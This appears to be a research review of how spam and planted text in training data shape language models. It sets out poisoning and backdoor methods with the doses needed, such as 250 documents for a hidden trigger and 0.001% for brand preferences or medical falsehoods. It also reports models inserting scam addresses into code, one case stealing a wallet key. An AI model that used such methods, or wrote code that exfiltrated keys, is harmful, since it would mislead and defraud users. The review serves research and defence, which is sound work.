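Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on the biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the researchers had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information a model had stored:

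capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

Models stored about 2 bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times.

The researchers then diluted the useful biographies until they made up only an eighth of the training tokens. In most of these runs, the rest of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, too many for the model to learn much about any of them. In one run, they came from biographies of just 1,000 people, whose details recurred constantly.

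| The other seven-eighths of the text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful facts stored, relative to 100 times with no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | all |
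| 1,000 people | 100 | all |

The losses in the first row mean that junk would cut the number of people whose details a model with 100 million parameters can store from about two million to about 100,000.

The last row is the most relevant to spam. Once a model has learned 1,000 biographies, repeating them gives it nothing new to store, which is probably why the repeats did no harm. The lottery phrase on the Chinese news page is this kind of repeated junk. Spam that is different every time, like the messages AkiraBot wrote for individual websites, is closer to the harmful kind.

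Gambling spam falls somewhere in between, because its phrases repeat heavily but its brand names change from year to year. Even so, the 2026 audit of 11 Chinese corpora found only about 107,000 distinct polluted tokens, which is a small number compared with the details of 100 million people.

These experiments used simple, artificial facts and much more junk than a filtered corpus would contain. The results are good evidence that varied junk can crowd out knowledge, but they can't be used to predict how many facts a commercial model loses to spam.

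### Labels that name the source

The marker in the table was a special token at the start of every useful biography. The model was not told what the marker meant, but it learned during training that the text after it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by starting every page with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org.

Later experiments on real web text support the idea, as long as the labels are specific enough. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), full web addresses and topic labels that a model wrote from the page's content both worked about as well as domain names, but bare endings such as .org did much worse. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels let a model match the results of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

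The benefit of labels may also depend on prompt length. Using artificial data, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that labels helped when a prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was.

A domain label is much less useful against injected spam, because the spam gets the same label as the text around it. Suppose that 2% of the text on a newspaper's site is casino spam that a hacker put there. The label marks the spam, like the articles, as text that is usually worth learning. This could even make things worse if the model learns more from everything on the site, but none of these experiments tested that.

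A quality score for each page has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Labeling each paragraph could work, but developers would first have to identify the spam, and then they could delete it instead.

A model may not need a label to tell crude spam from an article, because a string of casino keywords looks nothing like a news report. A fluent recommendation for a casino is harder to separate from the text around it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the useful text and the junk were both biographies in the same style, so only the label distinguished them.

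### Larger models and unfiltered text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether models need filtered text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the text many times, and compared the models' loss on three cleaner datasets. Lower loss means a model predicts text better.

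Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up.

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of artificial junk to the sample: made-up words in random order, and real web pages with their words shuffled. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as there was original text. The junk hurt small models, but it hurt larger models less. At 330 million parameters, most amounts of shuffled text eventually improved the results. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to occur together. A list of search keywords does too, though it shows much less if it repeats the same few words.

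This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so training repeated them hundreds or thousands of times. Developers with trillions of filtered tokens don't face that problem.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about 700 times the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the whole pool once, which is about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

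Average loss is also a poor measure of what a model has learned about particular claims. A model could predict ordinary text very well and still be biased toward one casino over another. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looked just like high-quality text, though they did not find large amounts of such text in Common Crawl.

An earlier study by Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that random noise raised a model's loss by much less than the noise's share of the data. They warn that the model can still do worse on particular tasks when its loss hardly changes.

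### The "brain rot" study

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, got a much worse result from junk, but under quite different conditions. They took four models that already worked as assistants and continued their training on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways:

- Engagement. Junk posts were short and very popular. The control posts were long, and nobody had liked, shared or replied to them.
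- Content. GPT-4o mini sorted posts by quality. Junk posts had superficial topics, exaggerated claims or an attention-seeking style.

Each model trained on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, then briefly on instruction examples. The table shows the scores of one of them, Llama 3 8B, for different mixtures of junk and control posts. In the reasoning test, the model works through school science questions step by step before answering. The long-text test measures how well it finds and combines information in a long passage.

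| Junk share of posts | Reasoning (engagement) | Long text (engagement) | Reasoning (content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Twitter training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |

Under the engagement definition, training data that was one-fifth junk did almost no damage, and the damage grew as the share of junk rose. Under the content definition, which is closer to spam, the reasoning score fell only when all the posts were junk.

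Most of the wrong answers came from models that skipped some or all of the reasoning steps. This may be partly because a model that has just been trained on many short posts tends to write short answers. But length does not explain everything, because the gap between junk and control was 16.6 points when Xing and colleagues chose posts by popularity alone, compared with 10.0 when they chose by length alone.

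Later training only partly repaired the damage. Even after training on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning. The junk does not explain the whole gap, because training on the control posts had also lowered the score by 5.1 points.

The study is weak evidence about spam in a pretraining corpus. Xing and colleagues limit their findings to Twitter data and the models they tested. The posts were also the last large body of text the models were trained on before instruction training, whereas spam in a pretraining corpus is mixed with far more good text from the start. The closest comparison in the table is the 20% row, which still has a much higher share of junk than most estimates give for spam in filtered corpora.

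### Planted preferences between brands

Graf and colleagues tested what planted text does by training models to favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured company for qualities such as safety, comfort or cost. They put 40 of these into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

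The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter. The poison rate, the share of training tokens that came from planted text, was 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. After pretraining, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text.

For the test, the team made a second version of each held-out answer with the two brand names swapped. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the version praising the planted brand. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the increase in percentage points over a model of the same size trained without planted text.

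| Model size | Pretrained: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Fine-tuned: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, preference for the planted brand rose 19.0 points in the largest pretrained model, from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points, about 14% of its original size. The smallest model kept about 40% of its increase after fine-tuning.

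The evidence for an effect in the larger fine-tuned models is weak. Each score comes from only 20 test questions per brand pair, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. In the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference after fine-tuning. However, all the changes were increases, which would be a little surprising if no effect remained after fine-tuning.

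The team also did not ask the models open questions, such as which car to buy, and count the recommendations. A small change in likelihood might never affect the answers users read, or it might change which option a model recommends when two are almost equally likely.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether the form of the text mattered. They wrote some of it as a transcript with user and assistant labels, some with the labels "Q" and "A", and some as unlabelled plain text. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference of the largest pretrained model rose by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points respectively. After fine-tuning, the changes were +2.6, +2.2 and −0.3 points.

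Plain text therefore worked about as well as a transcript in the pretrained models, but it had no measurable effect in the largest model after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, by contrast, plain text produced the largest increase after fine-tuning, 9.0 points. The team tested each pretrained model in the same format as its planted text, so these results don't show how well a preference carries over between formats.

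A filter could easily find labels, and rewriting often removes them. In Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test, about half of the claims that survived had lost their question-and-answer form. Claims without that form may therefore be both the most likely to get through a pipeline and the ones that fine-tuning removes best.

### A fixed number and a fixed share

Two claims about poisoning sound similar but have very different consequences. One is that an attack needs a certain share of the training data. The other is that it needs a certain number of documents. If T is the number of training tokens, r the share needed and L the average length of a planted document in tokens, the first claim gives:

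documents needed = r × T / L

If planted documents must make up a fixed share of the training text to affect a model, a model trained on ten times as much text would need ten times as many of them. If the number needed is fixed instead, the same number would be enough, at a tenth of the original share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which claim is right. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents.

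The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not dilute the effect.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares 250 with the number of documents of the same length needed to make up a fixed share of the training data. The last row extrapolates to a corpus the size of FineWeb, but Souly and colleagues did not train any models at that scale.

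| Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.001% share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 71 | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 1,550 | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.000003% | 89,000 | 8.9 million |

An attack that needed 0.1% of a corpus would be out of reach for most people who only post comments. But if 250 documents are enough, a larger corpus gives no protection, and may even make an attack easier because it takes in more of the web.

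Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They also found it when they planted examples during fine-tuning. According to the curve they fitted to their fine-tuning results for Llama 3.1 8B, a hundred times as much clean data raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success by only about a tenth.

Graf and colleagues fixed the share, so their larger models received many more planted tokens. Their results for pretrained models look different when sorted by number:

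| Model size | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Rise in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 260 million | 0.01% | 1.0 million | 15.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
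| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

The effect rises with the number of planted tokens and levels off at around 19 or 20 points. Models of 65 million and 709 million parameters moved by similar amounts when they saw similar numbers of planted tokens, although these tokens made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's training data. The fit is not perfect, as the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, more than the largest model did with 520,000.

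This suggests that the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the training data for brand preferences too, at least before fine-tuning. But the experiment was not designed to test this. A proper test would plant the same number of texts in every model's training data, as Souly and colleagues did.

The 250 documents were also enough for only one simple behaviour with a trigger that appears nowhere else, so the number isn't a general threshold. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

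### What later training removes

A planted effect matters to most users only if it survives the training that follows pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text planted. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

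The team planted four kinds of behaviour. Three needed a trigger.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

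The gibberish behaviour also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so an ordinary quality test would probably have missed the problem. The trigger for harmful requests still had some effect, often making the output incoherent.

The experiment in the last row is the closest to advertising. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 preferences between products, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. Even after preference training, the models tended to favour the planted side on questions they had not seen.

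Graf and colleagues borrowed this design and its three brand pairs, but found that little of the effect remained in their larger models. Too little planted text probably doesn't explain this, since their largest model was trained on 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of brands. The difference may come from fine-tuning, where the two teams used different chat and safety examples. Graf and colleagues' examples are newer and may overwrite more of what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning the same pretrained models on each set of examples would show whether this is the cause.

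Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic assistant training. They tried a simplified version on the models that switched to German, using examples that answered German questions in English, and this nearly eliminated the backdoor. But those examples targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, which a developer can't do without knowing about the backdoor.

These studies all measured what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier work did not test whether planted text could change what an agent does, such as which commands it runs. A preference that shifts one word in an answer could have larger effects if the model acts as an agent that buys products or installs software for a user.

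### False medical claims

Medical misinformation resembles spam more than a backdoor does, because it reads like ordinary text and needs no trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a popular training dataset. NYU Langone reports that the attacks targeted particular medical topics. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

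The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful completions at that rate as 4.8%. It doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, which could be much smaller. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall.

The unchanged benchmark scores are consistent with the brand experiments. A benchmark averages over many subjects, so false statements about a few medicines hardly affect the score. Researchers who clean a corpus and gain one benchmark point therefore find out very little about whether their model had learned a false claim from the original text.

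Alber and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks a model's answers against databases of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a check works only for subjects where someone has already recorded the correct facts, and no equivalent database exists for judging which online casinos to recommend.

The text that Alber and colleagues planted is probably a poor model of most pharmacy spam, because a list of drug names and discounts makes few medical claims. Their result is still a reason to take the pharmacy spam on hacked university and government sites seriously, since that spam may contain false claims about medicines.

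### From designed text to ordinary spam

Ordinary spam's one advantage over planted text is quantity. By the best estimate, spam makes up 2–3% of mC4's Chinese text, at least 20 times the highest poison rate in the brand experiments. The phrase "slot online" appears 33 million times in the Indonesian text of HPLT 3.0. If a few hundred thousand tokens are enough to shift a model's preference, some gambling phrases are well above that level.

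Injected spam is also repetitive, much like the planted brand text. If each of the 40 texts about a brand was around 50 tokens long, the largest model saw each one about 260 times at the lowest poison rate and 26,000 times at the highest. Despite this repetition, the model evidently learned a preference that applied to new questions.

However, most spam doesn't express a consistent opinion. The planted texts all argued, in full sentences, that one brand was better than another, whereas a keyword list mentions a casino without comparing it to anything. A model trained on the list many times will learn which words follow the casino's name, and perhaps to associate the name with gambling, but it is unlikely to learn that the casino is trustworthy.

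Each experiment planted praise for only one side, whereas a real corpus may contain competing adverts for hundreds of casinos, each described as the best. Some of these messages may cancel each other out.

The effect of planted text may also depend on how much other text there is about the subject. Even at a poison rate of 0.001%, 520,000 tokens of praise for Citroën over Renault may be more text than all the genuine comparisons of the two in the training data. An obscure betting site could be even easier to promote, because hardly anyone else writes about it. A false claim about Everest may be harder to plant because the data contains a great many correct ones, although Zhang and colleagues managed to shift some facts of that kind at a rate of 0.1%.

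Backdoor results are the hardest to apply to spam. A backdoor trigger works because it never appears in normal text, so no other training text teaches the model a different response to it. Nobody designs ordinary spam to plant triggers, but a rare gambling phrase could become one by accident if almost everything that follows it in the corpus is more spam. This would affect only users who typed the phrase or something close to it. Faults in deployed products are better evidence of whether this happens than backdoor experiments are.

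Graf and colleagues suggest that smaller languages may be at greater risk, which may be true if the harm depends on the share of spam in the corpus. If it depends on the number of spam documents instead, a large English corpus is no safer from the same amount of spam. The experiments on planted brands, false facts and gibberish were mainly in English, so they can't show which matters more for Indonesian or Thai.

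None of these studies tested whether spam has more effect on a trusted page than on a junk site. Researchers could insert the same number of identical casino adverts into newspaper articles for one model and into low-quality pages for another. They could then compare the two models' benchmark scores, recommendations and responses to the casino's name, before and after fine-tuning. Repeating the test with domain labels on every page would show whether the newspaper's name increases the adverts' effect on the model.

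## Faults seen in deployed models

Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial models, so outsiders usually have to judge the effects of spam from how the models behave. OpenAI's models are the best studied. Those released after GPT-4o, up to at least GPT-5, share its vocabulary, including the Chinese spam phrases.

### Asking models to explain and repeat spam phrases

In their 2025 study of that vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models on two tasks, using both polluted and normal Chinese tokens. In the first, the model had to explain a token, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the explanation fully matched the token's meaning. In the second, the model saw one example of copying and then had to copy a token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

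| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, polluted | Repeated, normal | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4o failed to copy almost half of the polluted tokens, although copying a short phrase is one of the easiest tasks for a language model. GPT-4-turbo copied all the same phrases correctly. Its older vocabulary lacks these tokens, so it processes each phrase as several short, common ones.

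GPT-4-turbo's explanations were still 13.9 points worse for the polluted phrases, probably because many of them are slang or obscure brand names. If that explains a similar number of points in GPT-4o's 44-point drop, the tokens themselves would account for the remaining 30 or so.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Problematic Tokens*, had already tried splitting up the tokens. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 to write a sentence with each of 166 Chinese tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary, which were two to eleven characters long. The whole token appeared in 45% of GPT-4o's sentences and 81% of GPT-4's. Given a phrase about a WeChat account and winning the lottery every day, GPT-4o wrote a sentence about learning new vocabulary.

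When the team split each token into separate words beforehand, the shares rose to 84% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-4. The split version was somewhat easier because a sentence could use the words in any order. But GPT-4o gained 39 points and GPT-4 only 10, so the long tokens themselves probably caused most of GPT-4o's failures.

### Undertrained tokens

A model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts when the token appears in the text. A token is undertrained if it is in the vocabulary but almost never appears in the training text. The model then has little information about what the token means or even which characters it contains.

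Willison (2026) describes an English example from 2023, in which GPT-4 could not repeat the string "davidjl" with a space before it and wrote "jndl" or "JDL" instead. The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting. Such a name could easily be common in the text used to build a tokenizer's vocabulary but rare in the text used to train a later model.

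The same thing could have happened to the Chinese spam tokens if OpenAI cleaned its text only after building the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the spam stayed in the pretraining data but was missing from later training. They point to the Chinese news page in mC4, where spam tokens appear close together. A model trained on such pages would learn to follow one spam token with another, which would explain why GPT-4o sometimes responds to a spam phrase with more spam.

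However, that page repeats one lottery phrase many times. A model trained on many such pages should be good at copying spam tokens, because its training data would have repeated them so often. The copying failures therefore fit better with a corpus that had most of its spam removed.

### The gpt-oss embeddings

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary, and anyone can download their weights and inspect the embeddings. An analysis from September 2025 measured the length of each embedding:

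‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the numbers in the embedding. About 936 tokens had embeddings with a length of around 2. Nearly all were reserved markers or bytes that normal text does not contain, so they had probably never occurred in training. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, so an embedding that training never otherwise adjusts should shrink to almost nothing.

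The Chinese spam tokens had not shrunk. Many had lengths of around 200, not far below those of common English tokens such as "code", at 244. This seems to suggest that they appeared in training.

Critics objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, and that the argument holds only if weight decay is applied in a particular way. Length is a poor guide to frequency, because the embeddings of fragments of Abkhaz, a small language of the Caucasus, also had lengths above 200. Training similar models with and without the spam and comparing their embeddings would be a better test.

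The same analysis also tested, four times for each token, whether GPT-5 and gpt-oss could translate the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name their language. Of the 49 phrases in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which Anthropic developed separately, got them all right.

A model is unlikely to translate a token it has never seen, so GPT-5's training text probably contained at least some of these phrases. The 19 failures suggest that others were very rare or absent, but four attempts per phrase is not many. One phrase appears in the results twice, perhaps because the vocabulary has versions with and without a leading space. GPT-5 was right at least twice on one entry and never on the other.

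The phrases the models recognised also tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.45). Some hits were spam, but others were lists of banned words for content moderation. GPT-5 may therefore have learned some of the phrases from lists meant to block them.

### Gambling phrases in failed tool calls

In early 2026, users began to find these phrases in text that OpenAI's models had written, usually where a tool call had failed. A tool call is a short structured message that a model writes to make other software do something, such as edit a file. If the message is malformed, the software may not recognise it, and it may be shown to the user as ordinary text.

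Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, that the company's coding agent, Codex, had put gambling phrases into its messages and into a file. Codex seemed to be trying to apply an edit both times. The captured output repeats the name of the editing tool, and between the repetitions are phrases such as 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") and the names of pornographic sites.

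Another user in the thread posted a log from 20 February 2026. In it, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a normal answer in Japanese about a plan for software tests, then wrote out a tool call as text with the lottery phrase in the middle. The command would only have printed the date. The user said that Chinese appeared only in long conversations, and that version 5.2 did not produce it on the same task. But the failed request contained 37,759 tokens, about 15% of the model's limit, so the conversation was not exceptionally long.

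A third user got gambling phrases and Thai text from GPT-5.2's chat model instead of a tool call. The model then repeated the tool's name until the user restarted the server. The same user also started a second thread, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, so the two accounts describe one case. The request used no web search, and the user found no Chinese in the model's instructions, so the text probably did not come from a web page or a hidden prompt.

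ChatGPT could not translate the phrases when the user pasted them in, but Google's Gemini could. Undertrained tokens would explain this, because ChatGPT would turn the pasted phrases back into the same tokens, while Gemini has a different vocabulary.

On the feedback board of an app called Alma, a user with the screen name 船长 ("Captain") reported similar text in the reasoning of Codex 5.2 and 5.3. The text included 大发快三, the lottery game named on the mC4 news page. The user accessed the models through an intermediary server, which could in principle have altered the text, but the output closely resembles the other cases.

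The fault was still there in GPT-5.4. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a company described failed calls to a tool that updated insurance details. The problem had started the week before, though the company had changed nothing, and a second customer replied that it was affecting their clients too. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user found a lottery phrase after the normal output of a scheduled task. That report doesn't name the model.

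OpenAI's support account asked for details, confirmed that it could see the Chinese characters in the February log, and later asked for the ID numbers of affected requests. It did not give a cause in the thread, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one elsewhere. The company does sometimes explain odd habits in its models. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes a growing tendency to mention goblins in metaphors to incentives in training.

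There seem to be no public reports of a model identified as GPT-6 producing gambling phrases, but the tokens are probably still in its vocabulary. Willison cites an experiment in which the same set of texts came to exactly 44,794 tokens for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. This strongly suggests that they share a tokenizer, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. The fault could have become rarer even if the vocabulary stayed the same, for example because OpenAI made tool calls more reliable.

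User reports are good evidence that the fault occurs, especially when they include logs, but they don't show how often. If OpenAI's models made a billion tool calls a day and one in ten million produced gambling phrases, there would be 100 cases a day, enough to fill a forum with complaints. Many other cases could go unreported because the software hid the failed call or retried it.

### Why the phrases appear

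One possible explanation is that the models trained on a great deal of Chinese spam and sometimes reproduce it. This would explain why one gambling phrase often follows another, but not why GPT-4o was so bad at copying these phrases. It also doesn't explain why they appear mainly in tool calls, when spam pages contain nothing like a tool call.

If the tokens are undertrained, it makes sense that models fail to explain and copy them. But a model should rarely write a token it has rarely seen, so something else must cause the tokens to appear in its output.

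A fault in tool calling could cause this, and tool calls also fail without any spam. In *GPT-5.2 occasionally fails to produce valid tool call*, a company reports that GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote a call's arguments as ordinary text, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did not in the same setup. Another user saw malformed calls in 6% of messages, a figure that covers all the failures and not just those with spam. One of that user's examples included a pornographic brand name.

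Models from other companies have had similar trouble. The software developer Ronacher found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 failed at tool calls about 20% of the time when continuing one user's session. The failures stopped when Ronacher turned on a setting that enforces the correct format. Ronacher's main hypothesis is that the model learned in training which mistakes Anthropic's own coding software would accept. In *Issue with weird characters appearing*, a user of Gemini 2.5 reports random foreign characters in structured output. Neither report mentions gambling, which fits the idea that malformed output is a general problem and that a model's vocabulary affects what appears in the malformed text.

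The other languages in the OpenAI logs also support this explanation:

| Model | Fragments that appeared with the Chinese spam |
|---|---|
| Codex, version not stated | Gujarati, Telugu, Hindi, Thai |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Armenian |
| GPT-5.2 chat | Thai |
| Codex 5.2 and 5.3, through an intermediary | Georgian, Abkhaz, the code term "numerusform" |
| GPT-5.4 | Thai |

Chinese spam in the training data would not alone explain why Armenian and Georgian appear. Some of the Thai is about free money and could be gambling spam, but other Thai fragments mean "read the full message" or refer to an oath of allegiance. The Thai word for that oath is also among the unusual tokens with long embeddings in gpt-oss.

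The fragments are not entirely random, though. The Armenian word means "commentary", and the Georgian and Telugu fragments are half-translated versions of the same word. In the message format that OpenAI published for gpt-oss, a tool call contains, in order, the tool's name, the word "commentary", a special marker, the word "json" and the arguments. In the February log, the Armenian word follows the tool's name, and the lottery phrase comes just before "json", where the marker should be. If GPT-5.3-Codex uses a similar format, the model wrote most of the call correctly but replaced "commentary" and the marker with rare tokens.

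The way a model chooses tokens suggests how this could happen. The probability of token i is:

P(i) = exp(h · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · uⱼ)

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and uᵢ is a list of output weights for token i. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises a token's score where the token occurs and lowers it elsewhere. For a token that rarely occurs, training mostly lowers the score, but only in the kinds of context that training covers. In an unusual context, the token's score may be too high.

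The effect would be much larger if the software stopped the model from writing the special marker. Suppose the marker has a probability of 99.9% and a lottery token 0.02%. With the marker blocked, the remaining tokens share all the probability, and the lottery token's chance rises to 20%. If the model writes that token, its presence in the context may make further spam more likely.

The GPT-5.2 case is weak evidence for this. The user had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the fault after removing both settings. The limit of zero may have conflicted with the request to call a tool. But an occasional fault can also stop appearing by chance, and the GPT-5.4 report doesn't mention a limit on calls. Researchers could test the idea on gpt-oss by blocking the marker and recording which tokens the model writes instead.

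An encoding error, in which software misreads the bytes of a text, would be very unlikely to produce a series of correctly written lottery names. Some users suspected one, and Codex has had that problem too. *Codex converting non-English strings to gibberish* describes files whose non-English text became unreadable.

Most plausibly, a fault in tool calling explains when the phrases appear, and a vocabulary full of rarely used spam tokens explains why so many of them are about gambling. Some spam probably also remained in the training data, since GPT-5 could translate many of the phrases. But the models could have produced these phrases without training on large amounts of spam, so the phrases are weak evidence about how well OpenAI cleaned its training text.

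### Scam addresses in generated code

A scam address in working code is harder to notice than lottery phrases in a failed tool call. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. The scammers had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, all trusted sites where anyone can publish.

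Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested how often models write such addresses:

1. They took about 307,000 addresses from two databases of known scams and found 28,570 pages that still loaded.
2. Language models read the text of each page and wrote programming requests that a developer might plausibly make on the same subject. This produced about 265,000 requests.
3. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 wrote code for the requests.
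4. Three scam detectors checked every web address in the code. The team counted a program as malicious if any of the three flagged an address.

On average, 4.24% of the programs the models wrote contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code. All the requests were based on scam pages, so the rate would be much lower for ordinary programming.

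The team then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious code, and tried them on seven models from 2025. The third column leaves out the 342 requests that mentioned a scam address or domain, because a model could have copied it from the request.

| Model | Malicious code, all requests | Malicious code, no scam address in request | Refused or filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
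| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe these figures as results of a stress test, not estimates of how often developers would encounter the problem. The requests had already caused failures in four models, so high rates were to be expected. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate is largely due to refusals. Among the requests that it and GPT-5 completed, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

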